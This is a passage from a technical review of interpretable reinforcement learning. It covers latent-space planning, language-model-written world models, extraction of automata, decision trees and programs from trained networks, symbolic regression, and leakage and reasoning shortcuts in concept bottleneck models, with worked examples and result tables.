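Next, Latplan needs a model of the moves. The simplest version compares the two codes in each pair. If a move changes `1010` to `1001`, the whole first code becomes the precondition, and the effect is to turn the third bit off and the fourth bit on. With this version, Latplan found the shortest solution, 31 moves, to one of the hardest sliding-tile puzzles. But it needed every legal transition in the puzzle beforehand, so it didn't have to infer any it hadn't seen.

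A second version learns from a sample of the transitions. One network sorts the changes into at most 128 kinds of action. Another learns which moves are legal, which is difficult because the images never show an illegal one. Asai and Fukunaga generated possible moves by applying every action to every state, and used a training method that works with a mixture of legal and illegal examples. They then tested the system on puzzles including *LightsOut*, a grid of lamps in which pressing one also switches its neighbours. The puzzles were made by random walks of 7 or 14 moves from the solution, with 100 of each kind and a limit of three minutes each.

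| Puzzle | Solved, 7 moves | Solved, 14 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles, handwritten digits | 72 | 6 |
| Sliding tiles, photograph of a mandrill | 100 | 9 |
| Sliding tiles, photograph of a spider | 94 | 29 |
| *LightsOut* | 100 | 59 |
| *LightsOut*, distorted picture | 96 | 75 |

Asai and Fukunaga attribute the failures to the time limit, since the search has to run several networks for every state it considers. Errors in judging which moves are legal also seem to matter. On the digit puzzles, the system accepted about 6% of illegal moves even when the resulting state was possible, and Asai and Fukunaga link such errors to the lower score there.

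Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also called *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, extended Latplan to produce a complete PDDL model for standard planners. They tested it on six domains, including a 15-tile puzzle. They also describe a *symbol stability problem*. A planner compares codes bit by bit, so if noise changes one bit of a familiar state, the planner treats it as a new state, for which it may have no moves. Even if noise flipped each of 200 bits independently just 1% of the time, a state would get its correct code only 13% of the time.

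The 2021 model uses 200 propositions called `z0` to `z199`. A typical action requires `z36` to be true, `z16` and `z194` to be false, and many more bits to have particular values. A person can view the plan as a series of redrawn pictures and see a tile slide, but the pictures don't explain why the model allows the move. Asai and Fukunaga concede that the meaning of the propositions is unclear to humans. Symbols can therefore be good enough for planning without being readable. People could at least give a short interpretation of most of the robot's symbols, probably because each came from one skill that people had designed and named.

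Latplan's code also has no objects or relations, so adding a tile means training again. An earlier prototype, Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning (Garnelo and colleagues, 2016), used an autoencoder to find simple objects in a grid game, sorted them into numbered types, and learned how to act from the relative positions of pairs of objects. Garcez and colleagues (2018) criticised how it learned and combined values, and proposed crediting a reward only to the object the agent had touched and giving nearby objects more weight in its decisions. The prototype's game was also far simpler than Atari, with a plain background and a few clean shapes.

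### Letting a language model supply the words

Large pre-trained models offer a different source of symbols, because they have already learned human vocabulary. In VisualPredicator (Liang and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model proposes predicates for a simulated robot, written as short Python functions. A function can compute its answer from positions or ask the model a yes-or-no question about the camera image. The system keeps the predicates that help predict when the robot's skills will work, plans with them, and uses failed plans to look for better predicates. Selecting predicates by how much they improve predictions about skills resembles the argument of Konidaris and colleagues, but the predicates' names now come from a model trained on human text.

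WorldCoder (Tang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the whole world model as a program. The agent stores the transitions it observes, and the language model must revise any program that contradicts them. The program must also allow at least one route to a reward, so that the agent has something to try. The experiments included *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, and other small grid worlds.

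PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) splits the program into many small ones, called experts, and tests them on the Atari games *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each expert describes one regularity and gives probabilities $p_i$ for what happens next. The system learns a weight $w_i$ for each expert and multiplies their predictions:

$$p(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{w_i}$$

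In an invented example, the player is at x = 60 and presses "right". One expert, "the player moves 4 pixels right", gives probability 0.9 to x = 64 and 0.1 to staying put. A second, "walls stop the player", gives the same outcomes probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The model raises each probability to the power of its expert's weight and multiplies the results. With weights of 1 and 2, this gives 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for moving and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for staying. Scaled to sum to 1, these values give a 0.64 probability of staying put. Anyone who can program can read both experts, but they also need the weights to understand the prediction. Predictions get harder to understand as the number of experts grows.

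*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models have written such programs only for symbolic inputs and outputs. The agent still needs a way to turn images into those symbols.

### When people write the rules and the network finds the objects

Andreoni and colleagues' method addresses only that missing step. People still name the concepts, such as `agent`, `wall` and `lava`, and write complete rules for how the world changes. A network learns to mark where each concept applies in an image of a grid. It is trained without labels for individual cells, using only a few yes-or-no labels for each recorded sequence of images, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

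To learn from such a label, the method uses soft truth values, as in differentiable logic. If $v_t$ is how true "the agent is at the goal" is at step $t$, the truth of "the agent reaches the goal at some point" is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - v_t)$$

With values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three steps, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.928. If the label is "yes", training raises these values, which adjusts what the network marks as the agent and the goal. The network also learns from the rules. For example, if the agent moves right but stays in the same cell, the cell to its right must be a wall. The network could satisfy this rule by never marking an agent, so the researchers stop the gradient from changing the "if" part. Without this restriction, the network learned the concepts poorly.

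They ran tests in two environments, each with ten random seeds. In *Ice Slider*, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge. In *Two Rooms*, it has to step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal while avoiding lava. The network recognised the concepts almost perfectly, with slightly lower accuracy in *Two Rooms* when it had only 50 training sequences. An earlier method that combines a network with logical rules recognised only some of the concepts when given the same rules and labels.

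The researchers also compared their method with LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model.

| Test | With named concepts and given rules | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| *Ice Slider*, up to 20 moves allowed | 100% | 69.1% |
| *Ice Slider*, only the shortest possible plan allowed | 100% | 3.6% |
| *Two Rooms*, door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |

LeWorldModel had some advantages, including a reward signal at every frame and a new observation of the environment every five actions. But it had to learn how the world works, while the other system was given the rules. The last row shows results with a moving door, which neither system had seen in training. Because the other system's rules are readable, the researchers could adapt it by replacing the door's rule, without changing the image network. LeWorldModel has no separate rule to replace.

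The comparison provides little evidence about how an agent could form its own symbols, because people supplied all the names and rules. The environments are also deterministic, and each image shows everything that matters. Even under these conditions, correct rules weren't enough to give the symbols the right meanings. When the researchers computed soft truth with minimums and maximums instead of products, another standard method, the network failed to learn the concepts at any amount of data. They warn that less complete rules could also allow the network to learn wrong meanings that still satisfy every rule.

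## How can a trained network be rewritten as states, trees or formulas?

The agents described so far used symbols that were defined before training or formed during it. An engineer can also train an ordinary network first and then look for a small, readable model that does the same thing. The usual method is *distillation*, in which a simpler "student" model learns to copy the decisions of the trained network, the "teacher." The SCoBots' decision trees were made this way.

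*Fidelity* is how closely the extracted model reproduces the original network. It matters most when the network stays in use and people read the extracted model to understand it, because any difference between the two will mislead them. If the extracted model replaces the network, the return it achieves matters more than its fidelity.

### When almost every decision matches

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of steps on which student and teacher choose the same action. For an agent, this can be badly misleading because each decision changes what the agent faces next. If a student matches its teacher 99% of the time, independently at each step, it completes a 200-step episode with no differences only 13% of the time. The measure also counts all differences equally, though some hardly matter and others end the game.

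Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct a case in which the student that agrees more often is far worse. With numbers filled in, it is a corridor of 21 cells, numbered from −10 to 10. The agent starts at 0 and has 33 steps. Moving down from cell −9 earns 33 points. Cell 10, at the right-hand end, earns 32.5, and cell −10, at the left-hand end, earns nothing. The teacher walks nine cells to the left and then moves down. Here are two very simple students:

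| Student | Decisions that match the teacher's | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 of 11 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 11 | 32.5 |

(The second student's only match is the last step out of the corridor, where it has no alternative.)

A better measure charges each decision for what it loses. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the teacher would collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and following the teacher afterwards. Bastani and colleagues prove that the losses along the student's own path add up exactly to the gap in return:

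$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\Big[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big] = \text{teacher's return} - \text{student's return}$$

In the corridor, the first student loses nothing until cell −9, where it walks past the prize and loses all 33 points. The second loses nothing on its first nine moves, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the prize in time, but it loses 0.5 on its tenth.

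### Questioning a recurrent network

The oldest target for extraction is the *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states. It reads one symbol at a time and looks up the next state in a table, based on the current state and the symbol. Some states mean "accept" and the others "reject". A recurrent network also reads symbols one at a time, but its state is a vector of continuous numbers.

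*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts an automaton with L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* uses queries about whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the answer must include a string on which it fails. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that with these queries, the time L\* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, whereas finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard in general.

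Suppose a network should accept strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects `1`, so the automaton needs at least two states. It accepts `11`, and adding a `0` never changes the answer, so L\* proposes a two-state automaton that switches state at every 1. If the network rejects `111111`, that string is a counterexample, and L\* has to add states.

Weiss and colleagues can answer the first kind of question by running the network. Answering the second kind exactly would require checking infinitely many strings, so they approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton, built by grouping the network's memory vectors into regions. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on it. Either the L\* automaton is wrong and the string is a counterexample, or the regions are too coarse and one of them must be split. Every counterexample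 is therefore real, but the process can end with an automaton that still differs from the network on some strings.

The method found the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages of 0s and 1s. For networks trained on 54 random languages, it recovered the exact language 36 times, with a 30-second limit on each attempt.

The method was also useful when it failed to produce a readable automaton. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The last automaton that L\* proposed for it had 134 states and an accuracy close to guessing. But within five seconds the method had found that the network wrongly accepts `25.net`, while 400 seconds of random testing found no such error.

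### State machines that play Atari

An agent needs an output at every step, so the automaton becomes a *Moore machine*, in which each state carries an action as its label. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from agents with recurrent memory:

1. They run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and the features it computes from the screen.
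2. They train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features, whose codes may contain only −1, 0 and 1.
3. They insert the autoencoders into the network, so that all information has to pass through the codes. If the score drops, they train the result further to match the original action probabilities.
4. They run the new network and list every memory code that occurs as a state, together with the state that follows it for each observation code.
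5. A standard algorithm merges states that are interchangeable.

On small artificial tasks with known answers, the procedure recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. The next table gives its results on six Atari games, with the smallest codes that Koul and colleagues tried.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
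| *Pong* | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| *Freeway* | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| *Bowling* | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 |
| *Boxing* | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| *Breakout* | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |

The loss in *Breakout* comes largely from the machine never pressing the fire button after it clears the first wall of bricks. The player has to press it to continue, so the machine runs out of time. This situation is so rare that the autoencoders barely learned to reproduce it, and failing there would hardly change a measure of average agreement.

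Koul and colleagues could interpret some of the machines. The *Freeway* agent pressed "up" at every step. The *Bowling* machine had only one observation symbol, so the agent wasn't using the screen. In *Pong*, each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, which suggested that the agent reacts to the screen and needs no memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, reached a different view of *Pong* by studying the machine before merging. They replaced every stretch without a choice with a single arrow, which left one decision point with three loops leading out of it. The choice of loop depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position, which alternates between odd and even rounds. When they deleted all the loops but one, the machine still scored 21 by replaying a fixed series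 of moves without using the screen input.

So one machine for *Pong* seems to need only the screen, while another needs only memory. Both can play perfectly because these versions of the games are deterministic. The same moves always produce the same frames, so an agent can choose its moves from either the current frame or the time elapsed. Danesh and colleagues found the same in all seven Atari games they tried. Their *Seaquest* machine had 46 decision points before pruning and none afterwards, yet it still scored 2,580. It evidently surfaced the submarine on time without reading the oxygen bar.

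Pruning deliberately changes the agent's decisions, so a pruned machine isn't a faithful copy of the original network. It shows that the game didn't require the agent to look at the screen. The original networks responded to differences on the screen, and a saliency map would have highlighted those differences as if they mattered.

### VIPER: copying a network into a decision tree

Decision trees suit agents that don't need memory. A tree fitted only to recordings of the teacher's games will make small mistakes and reach situations that the teacher never met. It won't have learned what to do there, because the teacher rarely gets into trouble and its games contain few examples of how to recover.

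DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm from 2011, solves this by letting the student play. The teacher then labels the states the student reached with the action it would have taken. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, adds weights to this loop:

1. The teacher plays some games, and the program stores each state with the teacher's action.
2. The program draws a sample from the stored states, favouring those where a wrong action would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
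3. The tree plays some games, and the teacher labels the states that come up.
4. These states join the stored ones, and the program returns to step 2. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state is the gap between following the teacher and taking the worst possible action:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

In the cart-pole task, a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps. As an invented example, suppose the pole is upright, and pushing left leads to 199 more steps while pushing right leads to 198. The state's weight is the difference, 1. Later the pole is tipping over, and the two pushes lead to 190 steps and 5 steps. This state's weight is 185, so it is 185 times as likely as the first to enter the sample, and training favors questions that help the tree choose the right push in such states.

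The weighting has some theoretical support. DAgger's guaranteed limit on lost return can grow with the square of the episode's length, but with the weights it grows only in proportion to the length, provided the student is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, because it requires a convex training problem and theirs isn't, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

It works well in practice. In *Pong*, the teacher was a network that plays from pixels, while the tree received positions, velocities and similar values. The table gives the number of nodes a tree needed to reach each score:

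| Score in *Pong* | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 questions, still too many for a person to keep in mind. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be to perform as well as they do.

### What a solver can prove about a tree

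Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. For *Pong*, they calculated how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes, which took just under 3 seconds for each of five game states. On a comparable neural network, the specialised tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and reached its one-hour limit on the fifth.

They checked a stronger property on a toy version of *Pong* with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. Because the tree and the game's physics both consist of linear pieces, a solver can search all the starting positions at once for one from which the ball gets past the paddle. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

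The researchers looked at the failure, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added one question at the top of the tree to handle it. The solver then proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and isn't too slow. Each check took under 5 seconds.

The solver found a starting position from which the tree fails but the original network doesn't. The conversion had therefore introduced a fault, even though both had perfect scores. The proof holds only for the repaired tree, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the original network.

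A tree with a single question achieved a perfect score on cart-pole. The safety proof for cart-pole covers only the first ten steps and uses simplified physics.

### Programs that drive a car

A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it is awkward for describing smooth steering. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* searches for short programs instead. A person writes a *sketch*, a grammar that defines the form the program can take. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allows `if` statements that choose between standard feedback controllers, and the search fills in the conditions and constants.

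The search starts from a trained network and repeatedly generates programs similar to the current one, keeping the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. It also collects the network's outputs for the situations that come up when the current program drives. It selects programs by their closeness to the network because the return changes too erratically from one program to the next to guide the search. The search stops when the return no longer improves.

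One of the programs it found controls acceleration. In simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001: target = 0.44
else:                         target = 0.40

accelerate = 3.97  * (target - RPM)
           + 0.01  * (sum of the last five values of target - RPM)
           + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's distance from the middle of the track and `RPM` is the engine speed, both on fixed scales. Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. In the middle of the track, the result is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08, so the car speeds up slightly. Anywhere else, the result is −0.08 and the car slows down. The program uses two of the 29 sensors it receives. A person can follow every step but can't tell from the program why 48.79 is a good constant.

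The next table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. "None" means the search found no program within twelve hours that could complete the race.

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without `if` | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network to copy | 2:07.09 | None |
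| Program that learned only from the network's own laps | None | None |

The last row is good evidence for training a student on the states it visits itself. The search also failed on both tracks without a sketch, so the sketch was just as necessary.

The program is 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But the programs carry over better to new tracks, finishing all four that the researchers tried, while the networks crashed on all four. The sketch pushes programs towards smoother driving than the networks', and this difference may partly explain why they did better on new tracks.

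### Trees that need no conversion

Copying a trained network into a tree works badly when no small tree behaves like the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this objection to VIPER, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues add in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that trees often have to be deep to represent a neural policy. The alternative is to train a tree directly by reinforcement learning.

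Yes-or-no questions block gradients, as strict logic does. Some methods therefore train a soft tree, which follows both branches with different weights, and convert it into an ordinary tree at the end. The conversion can change the output a lot. Suppose a soft tree gives 55% weight to a branch that steers fully right (+1) and 45% to one that steers fully left (−1). It steers 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, almost straight ahead. The ordinary tree follows only the heavier branch and steers fully right.

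In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) avoid converting a trained network into a tree by training the tree directly. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard yes-or-no splits whenever the agent acts, and treats them as gradual only when computing gradients. People later read the same tree that collects the reward in training, so the question of its fidelity to a network doesn't arise. They report better results than other tree-based methods on a set of benchmark tasks. Kohler and colleagues, writing before SYMPOL's final version appeared, saw a general trade-off between simpler policies and more stable training.

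### Formulas from physics, code from small networks

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers by trying combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and powers, favoring short formulas. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly as variables are added, so symbolic regression can't replace a large network all at once. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies it to one part of a network at a time.

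A graph network can be trained to predict how particles move. For each pair of particles, it computes a vector called the *message*. A penalty during training pushes most of the message's components to zero, so symbolic regression only has to find formulas for the few that remain. For example, if a component is 8 at distance 1, 2 at distance 2 and 0.5 at distance 4, the search will find $8/r^2$.

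The method recovered known force laws from simulated particles, although the components were sometimes mixtures of the horizontal and vertical force. This happens for the same reason that a network can't distinguish an object's position and brightness from mixtures of them. On a simulation of dark matter, the method found a new formula that was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. These results all come from supervised learning about physics, where short formulas probably exist, but they may not exist for a game-playing policy.

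*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into code. In a first step that resembles the extraction of Moore machines, an autoencoder translates the network's memory vector into whole numbers. Symbolic regression then looks for the rules that update them. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers one digit at a time has to store the carry, so its memory vectors should form two clumps, which become 0 and 1. The next carry is then 1 if at least two of the three values (the two digits and the old carry) are 1, a rule that fits in one line of code.

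MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 such algorithmic tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30, and together they solved 43. Unlike GPT-4, which could draw on code written by people, MIPS used only the trained network.

### Clusters as states

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) replaces the network's features with a cluster number. It first trains an agent and freezes its encoder, the part that turns the observation into a vector. It then sorts the vectors from many games into 64 clusters and trains a new policy that receives only the number of the nearest cluster. The whole policy could be written as a table with 64 rows.

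On a 7-by-7 Go board, this restriction did not measurably weaken the agent, which won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted version. Replacing a position's cluster with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the clusters do drive the agent's decisions. Some clusters matter much more than others. Playing random moves in the most common cluster, number 47, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while doing so in cluster 16, which is half as common, lowered it by 48.2.

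Unlike a concept in a bottleneck, "cluster 16" has no name, and the paper doesn't describe what its positions have in common. The clusters also depend on the random seed. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different seeds, the groupings had an adjusted Rand index of only 21%, where chance agreement would score 0%.

The high win rates also don't prove that 64 clusters capture the strategy of Go. A third agent's encoder put every position into the same cluster, so the agent received identical input throughout the game, and it still won 98% of the time. GnuGo on such a small board is evidently vulnerable to an opponent that ignores the position.

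### How far extraction has scaled by 2026

PRISM failed on *Breakout*. The original agent scored 15.1 points per life, and the version with clusters scored 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the clusters group frames that look alike, but the right move depends on which way the ball is travelling. More clusters might not help if the features don't contain the ball's direction.

Readable state machines have been hard to obtain when the environment is random. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to their Atari games, each episode passed through mostly new states, and they could not extract a readable machine. Even in Lunar Lander, a simple landing task, the machine had 1,426 states, and pruning reduced its decision points only from 195 to 184.

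Trees can handle harder tasks if they are made larger. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. The trees and programs also need inputs that are already readable.

Researchers have extended the query method from recurrent networks to transformers, though the targets are still automata for formal languages. It is an open question whether larger networks contain anything that a small model could capture. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their agents may memorise many move sequences and pick whichever best fits the current screen. Weiss and colleagues similarly suspect that no small automaton could represent what their email network had learned.

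## How can one tell whether a symbol means what its name says?

A cluster numbered 16 has no obvious meaning, but anyone who sees `red_light` in an agent's decision will assume that it is true when there is a red light and false otherwise. This assumption can fail in two ways. In *leakage*, the value of `red_light` also carries information about other things. In a *reasoning shortcut*, the network has attached the name to something else, such as pedestrians, but still gives the right answers in training.

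### Telling odd from even with "is it a 4?"

Most concept bottlenecks pass on a probability for each concept (a *soft* value) instead of a yes or no (a *hard* value), which makes leakage possible.

Suppose a network outputs the probability that a handwritten digit is a 4, and none of the images actually shows a 4. These are invented outputs:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
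|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "is a 4" | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The correct answer is "no" every time, so the hard values are all 0. A second network that has to tell odd digits from even ones can only guess if it receives just these values. With the soft values, it can use the rule "odd if the probability is above 0.07" and get seven of the eight digits right. The rule works because the probability also reflects the digit's shape.

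Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Half of their images showed odd digits and half showed even digits, with no 4s or 5s, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The second network should have scored 50% but scored 69%.

The concept network was trained first, without odd or even labels. Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier found leakage when both parts of the model train together, and suggested training them separately to prevent it. The new result showed that separate training isn't enough. A soft value depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it always carries some information about where the image lies relative to the others.

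Joint training can leak much more information. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, and the task was to tell whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had only two concepts, the signs of the first two numbers. When those signs differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends entirely on the third number. The researchers measured how often a random "yes" case ranked above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. A network given the two true signs scored 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also encoded the third sign.

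Leakage can mislead a reader about which concepts matter. In the same experiment, the model appeared to rely on the first sign more than the true rule does. Leakage can also make a correct edit harmful. In the digit example, a person who sees that the image is a 9 could change the value for 4 from 0.30 to 0, and the second network would then call the 9 even.

### Removing leakage, and measuring what remains

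An obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) aims to keep. It doesn't fully solve the problem when there are many concepts, either. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 groups of images, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless 0-or-1 concepts captured a surprising amount about the data.

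Other researchers add unnamed units to the bottleneck to carry extra information, so that the named concepts don't have to. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this as a proposed remedy. But when Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed unit for the missing third sign, the unit did not consistently learn that sign, and the named concepts still leaked information.

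Training can also penalise correlation between concepts, as Tiwari and colleagues do for the parts of their object vectors. This removes only one kind of dependence. If $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $u$ and $u^2$ have zero correlation, although $u$ determines $u^2$. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with uncorrelated concepts and could still predict each of three concepts from any part of its representation.

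A newer approach penalises leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty helped to reduce task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, while the error in the concepts fell by about half. Early in training, the values for the concept "athletic performance" differed depending on the class the model predicted, but later they nearly merged for the three classes shown.

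Such figures depend on how researchers define leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the accuracy that a model gains beyond the best possible predictor with true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\; 0)$$

In the odd-and-even experiment, this gives 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. But a model that leaks can still score zero if it also makes many other mistakes.

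*Measuring What Matters* instead compares amounts of information. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the final answer, compared with the concept's true value. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. The paper gives both for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
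|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design has an almost perfect leakage score, but according to the paper, it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. When the answer doesn't depend on the concepts, there is no pressure on them to carry extra information. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model also uses the concepts to reach its answer.

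Some leakage may be a useful warning. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if soft values predict the answer much better than hard ones, the list of concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. An engineer could then add the missing concept.

### Right sums from wrong digits

In a reasoning shortcut, a concept has the wrong meaning, whereas in leakage it usually keeps its intended meaning and picks up extra information. Reasoning shortcuts affect systems in which people write the rules and a network learns the concepts from the final answers, without concept labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed them in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

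The standard example is adding handwritten digits. A network reads each image as a digit from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule adds the two digits. Training checks only the sum. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use a tiny version in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, with just two training examples: 4 and 5 make 9, and 3 and 2 make 5. All of these readings give the right sums:

| | Image of 4 | Image of 5 | Image of 3 | Image of 2 |
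|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 swapped | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 merged | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The training loss is the same for all three, so nothing in training favours the correct one. To count the possibilities, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues consider every mapping $\alpha$ from the true concepts $g$ to the concepts the network reads. If $\beta$ is the rule that computes the answer, the number of perfect solutions is

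$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\, \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data} \,\big\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the mapping always gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A network can map four kinds of image to digits in 10⁴ = 10,000 ways. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings always give the right answer. One is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts. The count assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine one answer, and that the network reads every image of the same digit in the same way.

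The formula also shows how much each remedy helps in this example:

| Addition to training | Mappings left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Nothing |
| The network must redraw each digit from its reading | 36 | A decoder that works on these images |
| One labelled image of a 4 | 6 | One concept label |
| The network must also get the products right (20 and 6) | 4 | A second task with the same concepts |
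| One labelled image of a 4 and one of a 2 | 1 | Two concept labels |

Redrawing prevents the network from merging two digits, because a merged symbol wouldn't specify which one to draw. It doesn't prevent the network from swapping them, which is one reason *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) warns that redrawing can be insufficient. Labels are very effective here, but only if the network generalises from one labelled 4 to all other 4s. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) bases its remedy on prototypes of the concepts and similarly assumes that different concepts are well separated in the network's internal space.

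### What the remedies achieved in experiments

More data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of system on all 100 pairs of digits: DeepProbLog, which reasons with exact probabilities; Semantic Loss, which penalises answers that break the rule; and Logic Tensor Networks, which use soft truth values. When the network received both images together, between 83% and 100% of the near-perfect models had learned a shortcut. For example, a model could label two 2s as 1 and 3. When the same network processed each image separately, none of the models had a shortcut, because 2 + 2 = 4 then determines the label for a 2.

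Reading each digit separately is no longer enough when some combinations are missing from the training data. In a harder test, the researchers trained on only 16 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The next table gives the F1 score for the learned digits, which is 100 when every digit is right. The researchers say a score below 95 usually indicates a shortcut.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
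|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing the images | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Encouraging the use of all digits equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Equal use and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the same systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums. No single remedy worked, and even combining all three remedies failed for Semantic Loss. In a separate test with very few digit pairs, training on sums and products together brought the concept scores of all three systems above 98.

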